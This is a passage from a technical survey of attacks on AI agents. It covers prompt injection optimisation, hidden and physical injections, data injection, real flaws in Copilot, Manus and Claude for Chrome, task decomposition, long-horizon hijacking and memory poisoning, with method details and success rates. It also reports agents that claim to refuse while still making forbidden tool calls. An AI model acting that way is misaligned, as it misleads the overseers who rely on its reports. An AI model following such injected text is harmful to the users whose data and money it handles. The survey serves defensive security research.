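In each of these attacks someone had to find wording that the model would act on. In the notation used earlier, the agent takes action $a_t$ and receives observation $o_t$, which joins its history $h_t$. The attacker makes a change $\delta$ to the observation so that the next action is the one they want, $a^\star$:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \Pr\big(a_{t+1} = a^\star \mid h_t,\, a_t,\, o_t \oplus \delta\big)$$

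Here $\oplus$ means "with the change added", and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. This set might contain every string of at most $n$ tokens for text, or every change too small for a person to notice for an image. An outside attacker rarely knows the history $h_t$, so they need a change that works across many likely histories.

Most attackers in the research literature solve this informally. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 16 use handwritten templates, three use another language model to write the text, and four disguise the text in an encoding or an unusual file layout. The attacker tries a wording, checks the result and revises it. This requires no access to the model's internals, and a person can use knowledge that a search program lacks, such as how a company's compliance emails usually sound.

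In eight papers an algorithm does the trying, using only the target's responses. Chang and colleagues' search for a retrieval prefix shows how such a black-box search can work, although it maximises similarity to a question instead of the probability of an action. It keeps a separate probability distribution over tokens for each of the ten positions in the prefix, and at first every token is equally likely. In each round it draws 5,000 prefixes, scores them and keeps the best 20%. It then updates the probability of token $v$ at position $i$:

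$$p_i^{\text{new}}(v) = (1-\alpha)\,p_i(v) + \alpha\,\hat p_i(v)$$

Here $\hat p_i(v)$ is the share of the kept prefixes that have $v$ at that position, and $\alpha$, set to 0.55, controls how fast the distribution changes. Tokens that appear in good prefixes become more common in the next round. Thirty rounds take 150,000 queries, which cost about $0.21 with OpenAI's smaller embedding model. Searching for a prefix that changes an agent's behaviour would normally cost more, because each query requires running the agent. A provider could also notice thousands of failed attempts.

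The remaining six papers use gradients. With a copy of the model's weights, an attacker can calculate how a small change at each point of the input would alter the probability of $a^\star$, and so choose changes likely to help. Companies don't release the weights of most commercial models, so an attacker targeting one has to optimise against an open model and hope the result transfers.

Wang and colleagues point out that researchers still test defences mainly against handwritten attack templates. A defence that blocks familiar phrases may do much worse against text that an algorithm has found, which often reads as gibberish and contains none of those phrases.

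### Images and screens

Attackers can hide text in a web page so that an agent reading the page's code receives it but a person viewing the page doesn't see it. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, and page styling concealed many of the others. An agent that looks only at screenshots never receives text that the browser doesn't display. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes some agents that read the code but remove invisible content first. Against either kind of agent, the attacker has to put something on the screen.

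An attacker can use a deceptive pop-up, a box drawn over the page with a button that the agent appears to have to press before it can continue. People have learned to close these boxes, but an agent that treats every obstacle as part of its task may press the button. The click can then lead to a page with more instructions, as with the planted buttons that Huang and colleagues tested.

Small changes to pixels are much harder to spot. Here $\delta$ is an image the same size as the screenshot, and the limit is usually

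$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

which means that no colour value in any pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Gradients suit this problem well because a colour value can move by a tiny amount, whereas a word can only be swapped for another word. The trained patches in the screenshot experiment apply the same method to one visible region of the page, where the changes can be larger. Such attacks ordinarily need the model's weights, and they depend on the pixels arriving nearly intact. A screenshot makes this more likely than a photograph does, since there is no lighting or camera angle to disturb the pattern, but resizing or compressing the image could still spoil it.

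Attacks that use ordinary readable words in an image need no such precision. Models that handle both pictures and text tend to give written words too much weight, so a label can override what an object looks like. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average. Synthetic text in that benchmark had much the same effect as real handwriting, so an attacker could test a label on a computer before writing it on a sticker.

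### Signs in front of robots

Some robots and drones now use a vision-language model to choose their next action from a camera image. The model outputs its decision in words, which other software turns into movement. Anyone who can hold up a sign in front of the camera can put text into the model's context. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) showed that attacks using printed instructions can work without any access to the target system, and *Devil in the Lens* (2026) examines the same risk for wearable cameras.

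A sign with the right words often fails to mislead an agent. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed a driving system called DriveLM a scene with pedestrians crossing the road. The system correctly decided to stop, although someone was holding a sign that read "Proceed". When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the system decided to drive on.

They therefore search for wording and appearance together, including colour, font, size and position. An attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see, so they look for one sign that works across many images of the scene. They assume that the attacker can query the model in advance and knows the instructions its developer gave it. The highest success rates were 95.5% for a drone system that tracks objects, 81.8% for DriveLM and 72.8% for simulated emergency landings by a drone. On a real robotic vehicle,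 the success rate was at least 87%.

These are the best results for each system, so they are weak evidence of what a typical attacker would achieve. The search also targets the model's written decision, so a vehicle with a separate collision sensor might brake whatever the model had written. A drone that lands in the wrong place, however, may have no comparable safeguard.

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026) tested cruder attacks on a robot arm that sorts objects, using 20 printed messages in three scene layouts. Some messages redefined the task and others claimed authority. Covering all text before the image reached the model stopped every attack, but it also prevents a robot from reading useful text, such as the label on a medicine bottle.

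### Corrupting data that the agent trusts

In the attacks described so far, the agent mistakes hostile text for an instruction. Choi and colleagues describe a different method, agent data injection, in which the agent mistakes hostile text for a fact supplied by its own software. The agent keeps doing the user's task but acts on false information.

They divide the context into instructions $I$, trusted data $D_T$ and untrusted data $D_U$. For an email, the software supplies the sender's address, so that is trusted data. The sender writes the body, so that is untrusted. In both kinds of attack, the attacker adds some text $D_A$ to the untrusted part. What differs is how the model interprets it:

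$$\text{Instruction injection:}\quad \text{LLM}(I, (D_T,\, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \| D_A,\, (D_T, D_U))$$

$$\text{Agent data injection:}\quad \text{LLM}(I, (D_T,\, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I,\, (D_T \| D_A,\, D_U))$$

The model behaves as if the added text were part of its instructions in the first line, and as if it came from trusted software in the second.

Suppose the assistant receives its mail as a list of records, each with fields for the sender and the body. An attacker writes a body that imitates the end of one record and the start of another, and names the owner's colleague as the sender of the second. Ordinary software still parses this as one email, because it follows exact rules about which punctuation marks end a field. The language model has no such rules and often treats the text as two emails, and it can do so even when the punctuation is wrong. When Choi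 and colleagues replaced the expected quotation marks and brackets with other characters, including dollar signs, the attack on GPT-5.2 still succeeded in 35.8–43.3% of cases.

On web pages, an attacker can make an agent click a different element from the one it meant to click. Some browser agents number every element on a page and send the model the list. When the model chooses number 3, the software clicks whatever it has stored under that number. Choi and colleagues put a line in a product review that looked like a "Read More" button and carried the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent summarising the reviews tried to click "Read More" and bought the product instead. This type of attack worked on Claude in Chrome (Anthropic's browser extension), Google's Antigravity and an agent called Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked for approval before clicking but didn't identify the element.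 ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the attack because it labels elements with random codes that an attacker can't predict.

To measure the weakness, they tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 157 cases built from emails, calendar entries, web pages and similar records. The models had to answer simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment, and an attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's data. Attack success rates ranged from 31.3% to 43.3% for structured records and from 33.3% to 100% for web pages. Both OpenAI models failed every web page test. The tests used the models without the software that surrounds a complete agent.

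A second experiment used a complete agent built on GPT-5.2 in the AgentDojo test environment. Of 108 data injections, 49.1% succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 ordinary instruction injections. Choi and colleagues then added Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that scans incoming text for hostile instructions. It flagged 326 of the ordinary injections and none of the data injections. Such classifiers learn to recognise commands, but a false sender's name contains no command, and a forged record looks like the genuine records around it.

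Another kind of detector checks whether the agent's actions match the user's request. It approved 94 of the 108 attacks. Clicking "Read More" fits a request to summarise reviews. The detector referred the other 14 to a human, but identified the real problem in only one and gave unrelated reasons for the rest.

The comparison between 49.1% and 0.2% needs some care because the data injections were new, while the 935 ordinary injections come from a public benchmark, and developers may well have trained their models to resist text of that kind. The result shows that familiar commands fail against this model, not that commands in general do. The attacker must also know how the agent formats its data. Choi and colleagues often learned this by running the agent or reading its source code, but sometimes had to jailbreak the model to reveal it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged their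 reports.

### Three flaws in real products

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and company files. Researchers at Aim Security sent an employee an email whose instructions looked like a request to a human colleague, so Microsoft's injection filter let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the email's instructions, and put confidential details into the address of an image in its reply.

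Two more defences should have stopped the data from leaving. Copilot removed outside links from its replies, but it missed links written in an alternative format. The employee's browser would also have refused to load an image from an unknown site, so the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the browser trusted, and the service passed it on to their server. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it. Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click anything, although they did have to ask a question that brought the email into Copilot's context.

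Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The flaw made theft from a widely used product possible, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, and only researchers are known to have exploited it.

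The second case concerns Manus, a general-purpose agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports tests by the security company Salt Labs in 2026. Manus recognised a plainly written injection in an email and warned its user. The researchers then disguised a small program with JSFuck, a way of writing JavaScript using only a handful of characters. Manus tried to decode the strange text, ran the program in the process, and warned the user only afterwards.

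The test program was harmless, but a hostile one could have attempted anything that Manus's working environment allowed. That might have included the kind of attack described in Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, in which an injection in a PDF file made Manus leak the password to its own programming server, giving the attacker full remote access. Salt Labs reported the email flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it no longer works. TechRadar mentions no victims.

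In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security disclosed a flaw in Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. The agent has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, and it doesn't check whether a person made the click. Another browser extension can therefore forge a click, without using hostile text, and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, as *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains. The victim must already have installed an extension that can alter pages on Anthropic's site. In the default mode they must also approve the task, but with "Act without asking" turned on, it runs without approval.

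Anthropic had already reduced the danger in May by limiting outside callers to those fixed tasks in response to an earlier flaw. Malwarebytes notes in *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* that this restricted what another extension could request but not who could make requests. Manifold reported the forged clicks on 21 May. According to IT-Branschen, Anthropic confirmed the report and said it was already tracking the problem as part of a larger security effort. The Hacker News (2026) examined the current version and found no patch as of 14 July. It describes what an attacker could do but identifies no victims.

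A filter for hostile text could not have prevented this, because the agent received a legitimate task from an illegitimate source. In August, Cyber Security News (2026) reported research by Zenity in which indirect injection against Claude's browser agent led to the takeover of users' accounts. Some websites, including Anthropic's own, let people log in through a link sent by email. An attacker who could make the agent read that email could use the link to log in as the user, and from there reach any other services the user had connected to Claude.

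## Attacks on planning over many steps

Agents carry out tasks by breaking them into a series of steps. An attacker can target the plan so that the steps cause harm together, even though each one looks acceptable. Safety checks can miss this because they usually examine one message or tool call at a time.

### Three permitted steps

Suppose the assistant's document tool also gives it access to the staff directory at its owner's workplace. This time the owner is the attacker, and wants to pass a colleague's home address to a man who has been harassing her. The model would probably refuse if the owner stated this purpose. So the owner asks it to open the colleague's profile, then to read out her address, then to send the address to someone the owner describes as a friend who wants to mail her a birthday card. The owner is allowed to view the directory, and the assistant is allowed to send mail.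 Mo and colleagues describe the same three steps in their task decomposition scenario.

Write $c(a) = 1$ if a check approves action $a$ on its own, and $H = 1$ if the whole sequence does harm. Then

$$c(a_1) = c(a_2) = c(a_3) = 1 \quad \text{and yet} \quad H(a_1, a_2, a_3) = 1$$

Making $c$ more accurate doesn't solve this, because each action also belongs to many harmless tasks. A check on the whole history would do better, since it could detect that the address came from a staff directory and is being sent outside the company. But it still couldn't determine whether the birthday card was real, because the harmless and harmful versions contain the same three calls and only the owner knows the purpose.

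An attacker can also keep the full history from the model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used its programming agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The operators posed as employees of a security company testing its clients' defences. They split the work into small technical jobs that looked routine for such a test, and gave the model these jobs without the wider plan. Their own software kept track of the campaign, and people stepped in mainly to approve its major stages. These details come from Anthropic's own report. The company could look for patterns across the group's accounts, which is impossible when checking a single request.

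Software can search for harmful sequences of steps. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a method for testing personal agents, uses tool descriptions to work out what each tool does, what harm it could cause and what must be in place before it can run. From this information it builds a graph of 914 tools with 29,367 one-way links. It starts from a tool that could cause the chosen harm and follows links backwards at random to find steps that might lead to that tool. Another model then turns the path into requests and adapts them to the agent's replies. There are too many possible paths for a developer to realistically list the dangerous ones in advance.

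### Do refusals learned in chat carry over?

A malicious user may not need to disguise the task if the model's refusals are weaker when it has tools. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first tests of this. It has 110 harmful tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. In one, the agent has to find someone who forges passports, get their contact details and email them an order. Each task comes in four versions, with or without certain details and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440 versions.

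The tools are simulated, so the agent places no real orders. Each task requires two to eight tools, often in a set sequence. Hand-written rules give partial credit for steps such as emailing the right person, and a language model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email asks for a passport. The harm score is the average over all tasks. Unlike a refusal rate, it shows whether an agent that agrees to a harmful task can carry it out.

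Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%. GPT-4o refused 48.9% and scored 48.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%. A single jailbreak template, written for chat models and slightly adapted, raised the harm score to 72.7% for GPT-4o and 68.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Llama 3.1 405B stayed at 4.3%, and Claude 3 Haiku's score fell.

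Andriushchenko and colleagues found little sign that jailbroken models start refusing partway through a harmful task. On the harmful tasks that it didn't refuse, the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82.0% on harmless versions of the tasks. This matters for long attacks because a model that started refusing with probability $r$ at each of $n$ steps would finish with probability $(1-r)^n$, so even a modest $r$ would spoil many of them.

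They also rewrote 76 of the tasks so that a chat model could answer them without tools, and compared how often four models refused:

| Model | Plain request, agent | Plain request, chat | Jailbreak, agent | Jailbreak, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

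For plain requests, every model refused less often as an agent, but the gap was only about seven points for the three Claude models, which could be chance with so few tasks. With the jailbreak, the gap was much larger for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unchanged for GPT-4o and reversed for Claude 3 Haiku. The jailbreak template had been adapted for tool use, which may explain part of the increase.

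Browser agents showed a much wider gap. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) wrote chat and browser versions of 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o complied with 12% of them in chat and 74% as a browser agent. When people reworded the requests that the agent had refused, the total rose to 98%. Compliance rose much less for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, reaching 11% and 10% in the browser without rewording. An attempt counted as compliance whether or not it achieved anything.

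To find the cause, Kumar and colleagues put a long web page in front of the chat requests, which made only Gemini 1.5 noticeably more compliant, and gave the models dummy tools, which made little difference. They suspect that refusal training had included too few examples of agents at work. That fits the results, but they could not test it directly without access to the training data. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), other researchers found a similar effect for programming agents, where putting a model inside an agent made jailbreaks 1.6 times as successful on average.

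All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The comparison still matters for evaluation because it showed that measuring a model's refusal rate in chat was not a substitute for testing the agent.

### Refusing in words but acting anyway

Kumar and colleagues also saw agents apologize and then carry on with the task. This still happens with more recent models. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.1 opened a product page, typed a spam review and submitted it. Its final message said that it couldn't help with submitting spam. A test based only on this message would have counted the run as safe.

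Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often words and actions diverge. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on jobs in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. For a run $x$, they record a gap when

$$\text{GAP}(x) = \text{refusal in text}(x) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{leak in text}(x) \;\wedge\; \text{forbidden tool call}(x)$$

All six models produced such runs. There were 219 such runs even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. The design included about 4,500 jailbreak attempts with that prompt, so the rate would be near 5% if the count covers all of them. A low rate isn't reassuring by itself, since a model that never refuses also has no gaps.

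Switching from a system prompt that urged caution to one that encouraged tool use changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a library they had written to block forbidden calls. It reduced leaks in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls just as often.

The scoring rules make some of these runs look worse than they were. In most of the fields, any call to a tool that holds sensitive data counts as forbidden, and refusal is judged from the first message after the tool calls end. A model that opened patient records, realised what they were and declined to pass them on would therefore count as a gap. Opening the records still matters in a hospital, but it is a lesser failure than sending them to a stranger.

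### Attacks that unfold over a long task

Baek and colleagues list attacks over long tasks among the threats covered less in the 22 studies they selected. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark specifically for these attacks, with 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. One language model plans the attack, a second carries it out and revises it after each reply from the agent, and a third judges whether it has worked. The benchmark tests four kinds of attack besides poisoned memory.

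In intent hijacking, a malicious user invents roles and stories to talk the agent into the whole harmful task over several turns. In tool chaining, the user is also malicious but splits the task into tool calls that each look harmless, as the owner did with the address.

The other two work through content that the agent reads. Objective drifting changes the agent's goal. A shopping agent told to find the cheapest product might read one description after another that stresses a certain brand, until it puts the brand before the price. Task injection adds a second task, along with an intermediate step that connects it to the first. If an assistant is adding an event to the calendar, an abrupt order to send an email would look out of place, so the attacker first gives it a reason to search the inbox. Sending an email then looks like a natural next step.

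These are the attack success rates:

| Agent's model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 73.7% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 15.8% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% |

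Newer models have replaced the last three, but their results show uneven progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection and most attempts at persuasion, yet tool chaining succeeded against it nearly three-quarters of the time. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its safeguards detect a harmful task but miss it when it is split into steps. That is probably right, although it's less clear what the model should have done. An agent that refused every call that could form part of a harmful chain would also refuse much ordinary work.

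They also compared task injection with a single message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first. The longer attack raised the success rate from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o and from about 2% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1, while the rate barely changed on Gemini 3 Flash and stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longer attack could also adjust to the agent's behaviour and try again, so spreading it out may not explain the whole increase. In AgentHarm, sampling GPT-4o five times with the same jailbreak and keeping the best result raised its harm score from 70.7% to 83.7%. The roughly tenfold increase on GPT-5.1 is harder to explain by repetition alone.

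Defences designed for single messages had mixed results against long attacks in tests by Jiang and colleagues, though they conclude that such defences often fail. A small classifier that looks for hostile instructions in tool results cut the success rate of task injection on Qwen-3 from 93.1% to 6.9%, and that of objective drifting on GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 7.8%. Repeating the user's request at every round did not reduce task injection on Qwen-3. Tool chaining was the hardest attack to stop. The better of two defences still let through 46.7% of tool-chaining attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as one would expect when no single message contains anything hostile.

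### Steering the agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Write $r_t$ for this text at step $t$. The model produces it from the history, and it then influences the action:

$$r_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, r_t)$$

An attacker who can get the right sentence into $r_t$ can rely on the model to reach the intended conclusion. Zhang, Yang and Li (2025) automated this in *UDora*. Their method runs the agent and finds the places in its reasoning where a mention of the attacker's chosen action would fit most naturally. It then searches for a string that makes the model write this mention when added to the input. The reasoning changes as the string changes, so the method repeats the process for each new string. The search relies on the model's internal probabilities, so it is best suited to open models.

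Someone reading the log would find an argument that leads to the harmful action, apparently in the agent's own words. Such logs can mislead even without an attack. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment in which models used hints to reach an answer but mentioned them in fewer than 20% of cases.

Written reasoning can also protect an agent. When Andriushchenko and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason before each action, it refused 61.7% of plain harmful requests, up from 48.9%. The benefit disappeared with the jailbreak template, where the harm score was 72.6% with reasoning and 72.7% without it.

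### Costly loops

An attacker may only want to waste the agent's time and its owner's money. For example, every page of a shared document could end with a note that one more page remains, and an assistant summarizing the document would keep fetching pages. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated attacks of this general kind in *Breaking Agents*, making agents repeat actions or take irrelevant ones.

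The cost grows faster than the number of steps, because the model reads its whole history again each time. If the history starts at $L$ tokens and every round adds $m$, then $n$ steps require the model to read

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(L + (t-1)m\big) = nL + \frac{m\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With $L = 5{,}000$ and $m = 500$, ten steps come to 72,500 tokens and a hundred steps to almost three million, about 41 times as many. Providers often charge less for text that the model has already processed, which softens the effect, and a limit on the number of steps caps it. But a low limit also cuts off long tasks that are genuine.

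Repetition can harm other people too. Kumar and colleagues included requests to repeatedly guess a password and click on an advertisement. A single login attempt is ordinary, so their test records harm only after more than three login attempts.

### Harmful and misleading orders to robots

When a language model plans a robot's movements, a malicious user can try to jailbreak it just as they would a chat model, but the attack has to produce a plan that the robot can carry out, not just harmful text. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) used one language model to propose prompts, another to score the replies, and a further check to make sure that the robot's software could execute the result. They tested the attack on a simulated self-driving system, a wheeled robot and a commercial robot dog, with tasks such as blocking an emergency exit. Success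 rates often reached 100%. The models are now old, and an executable plan doesn't guarantee that a robot would complete it in a busy building.

A misleading order, such as the hypothetical one naming a sink that doesn't exist, doesn't have to mention any harm, so training the model to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't help. The robot would have to check that the sink exists before it starts washing and, if it can't find one, ask the user.

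## Poisoned memory

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile entries, such as the note about contract mail that the newsletter might leave behind, in a store that the agent consults in later tasks. A poisoned memory needs only one successful write, unlike an ordinary injection, which has to be in the context every time it works.

### How an agent remembers

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, June 2026), a systematic study, distinguishes three types of long-term memory. Factual memory holds statements about the user or their surroundings, such as a preferred airline. Experience memory holds records of past tasks and how they turned out. Procedural memory holds instructions the agent follows for a particular kind of task.

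Entries get into memory in four ways. The agent may follow an explicit instruction, from a person or in a document, to remember something. The system prompt may instruct the model to save whatever seems relevant. When the context fills up or a session ends, a model may summarise the conversation and keep the summary, which is called compaction. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. An explicit instruction specifies what to store, but in the other three cases a model selects it from a context that mixes the owner's words with text from strangers.

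The model that selects what to save in memory may not be the agent's own. ChatGPT's model saves a memory with a tool call, while in Mem0, an open-source memory system, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and extracts facts.

To find old entries, many agents use the embedding search described earlier for emails. Each entry has a key, which the software compares with the new request, and a value, which the model reads. For example, the key might be an old request and the value the steps the agent took. With $E$ for the embedding model, the similarity between a request $q$ and a key $k$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

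$$s(q,k) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(k)}{\|E(q)\|\,\|E(k)\|}$$

The software adds the $K$ highest-scoring entries to the context before the model takes its first action. Other systems have a second model choose the entries, or put every stored memory into the context.

### A preference that redirects an invoice

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to summarise a newsletter. One passage contains a false statement that the owner prefers to send invoices through a certain billing address, which belongs to the attacker. The assistant writes an accurate summary and also saves the false preference to memory.

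Three weeks later, the owner asks the assistant to send a client an invoice. The software searches the memory for entries about invoices and finds the preference, so the assistant sends the invoice to the attacker, who can change the bank details and forward it to the client. A filter scanning that day's mail would find nothing, because the newsletter is no longer in the context.

The attack succeeds only if all three stages do:

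$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

With made-up values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the chance of redirecting one invoice is 0.2. But the entry stays in memory, so the attacker gets another chance with each new invoice. If the outcomes for different invoices are independent once the entry is there, the chance of redirecting at least one of $n$ is

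$$P(\text{written}) \times \big[1 - (1 - P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}))^n\big]$$

For five invoices this gives 46%. A defence that cut the chance of writing to 0.1 would lower it to 9%, but one that cut the chance of acting to 0.1 would lower it only to 17%. Real outcomes are probably not independent, since an agent that ignores the entry once may well ignore it again. Still, the calculation shows why it helps to stop the entry from being saved.

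### Writing directly to the store

Attacks on memory differ in the access they need. Anyone who can write to the store can add any entry they like, whether they work for the company that hosts the database or can edit a public source that the agent searches, such as Wikipedia. If several people share one memory, any of them may be able to plant an entry just by asking questions. The sender of the newsletter can't write to the store or question the agent, and has to rely on the assistant to read the text and save it.

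*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can write to the store. The attacker plants entries that the agent retrieves whenever a request contains a short trigger phrase. Other requests work normally. The effect resembles a backdoor in a model's weights, but the attacker doesn't have to train the model.

Each planted key is an ordinary request with the trigger added, and its value is an example of the harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a self-driving car. To find a good trigger $x$, the attacker adds candidates to a sample of requests and looks at where the embedding model places them. Let $D(x)$ be the average distance from these requests to clusters of genuine entries, and $S(x)$ their average distance from their own centre. The attacker then solves

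$$\max_x \; D(x) - \lambda\, S(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. This moves requests with the trigger away from the genuine entries and close to each other. A new request containing the trigger should land in the same region, where the nearest entries are the planted ones. The search also requires that the retrieved examples make the harmful action likely and that the trigger reads naturally in a sentence.

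Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three agents that used GPT-3.5 or Llama 3. They planted 20 entries among about 23,000 in a driving agent's memory, 4 among 10,000 passages for a question-answering agent, and 2 among about 700 records for a healthcare agent. They report a poisoned share of under 0.1%, although for the healthcare agent it is closer to 0.3%. In 81.2% of tests, the agent retrieved only planted entries. The attack had its intended final effect in 62.6% of tests, and accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1% on average. The abstract claims over 80% attack success, which matches the retrieval rate rather than the rate of the final effect.

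The figure for the final effect may also include the agent's ordinary mistakes. One version of the question-answering agent reached the attacker's outcome in 72.3% of tests, but took the target action in only 22.5% of the tests where retrieval had succeeded. Without an attack, that version got more than half of its questions wrong.

### Planting entries by asking questions

AgentPoison also requires the trigger to appear in another person's request. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that attackers often can't arrange this or write to the store. Their attack, MINJA, uses only ordinary questions. It assumes that all users share one memory and that the agent uses old records as examples.

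Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a note claiming that A's records are now filed under B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning and looks up B, and the software stores both the question and the reasoning. The attacker then asks again with a shorter note. The agent can now retrieve its earlier answer as an example, so it makes the same switch with less prompting. After the attacker has shortened the note four or five times, nothing is left of it, and the agent's memory contains an ordinary question about A stored with reasoning that switches to B. When a doctor later asks something similar about A, the agent retrieves this record and may follow it.

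Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents that handled health records, shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the intended false record, and 76.8% of the victims' later questions led to the wrong reasoning. The success rate was 57.0% for attacks that swapped one patient for another and 98.9% for attacks on the GPT-4o shopping agent.

In most tests, the attacker sent 15 questions alongside 50 harmless ones, nearly a quarter of the total. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The attack's success rate stayed above 80% in the other two settings they tried. An agent's memory in a busy hospital would contain many more genuine records, and the models in both this study and AgentPoison are now old, so neither set of figures is a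 good estimate for current agents.

### Text that the agent chooses to save

Dash and colleagues examine attackers who can only place text where the agent will read it. They trace memory poisoning to nine weaknesses in the model, the system prompt and the surrounding software. For example, a system prompt may tell the model to save "important" information without saying what counts as important, and the software may store what the model selects without checking it. They derive six classes of attack from these weaknesses.

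They built a benchmark of 3,240 cases to measure them and ran it on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, a language model judged whether the hostile instruction had reached the agent's memory. If it had, a new session with a related request tested whether the agent acted on the instruction.

| Attack | How the entry gets saved | OpenClaw: written / then acted on | HERMES: written / then acted on |
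|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | A document tells the agent to remember something | 18% / 44% | 43% / 86% |
| Conditional command | The command takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as a yes | 68% / 14% | 76% / 93% |
| Repetition | The same claim appears so often that the summary keeps it | 45% / 11% | 85% / 70% |
| Plausible fact | A false policy or fact seems worth saving | 8% / 6% | 65% / 42% |
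| False precedent | A forged record describes a past task that went well | 32% / 12% | 73% / 35% |
| Procedure | The agent turns a task with a hostile step into a reusable procedure | Not applicable | 58% / 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the products gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves information more freely than OpenClaw and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves from its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

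Dash and colleagues conclude that the write and retrieval policies that help agents with long tasks also make them easier to poison. This makes sense, since an attack can't fail at retrieval if the poisoned entry is always in the context. But the two agents differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of these policies. The benchmark also measures only attacks, so it doesn't show how much performance HERMES would lose by saving less.

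Injection detectors can miss the false billing preference, as they missed the forged records described earlier. PromptArmor, the best of the four detectors Dash and colleagues tested, caught 84% of the attacks in the first three rows but only 42.5% of the others. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help.

### Planting in one session, acting in another

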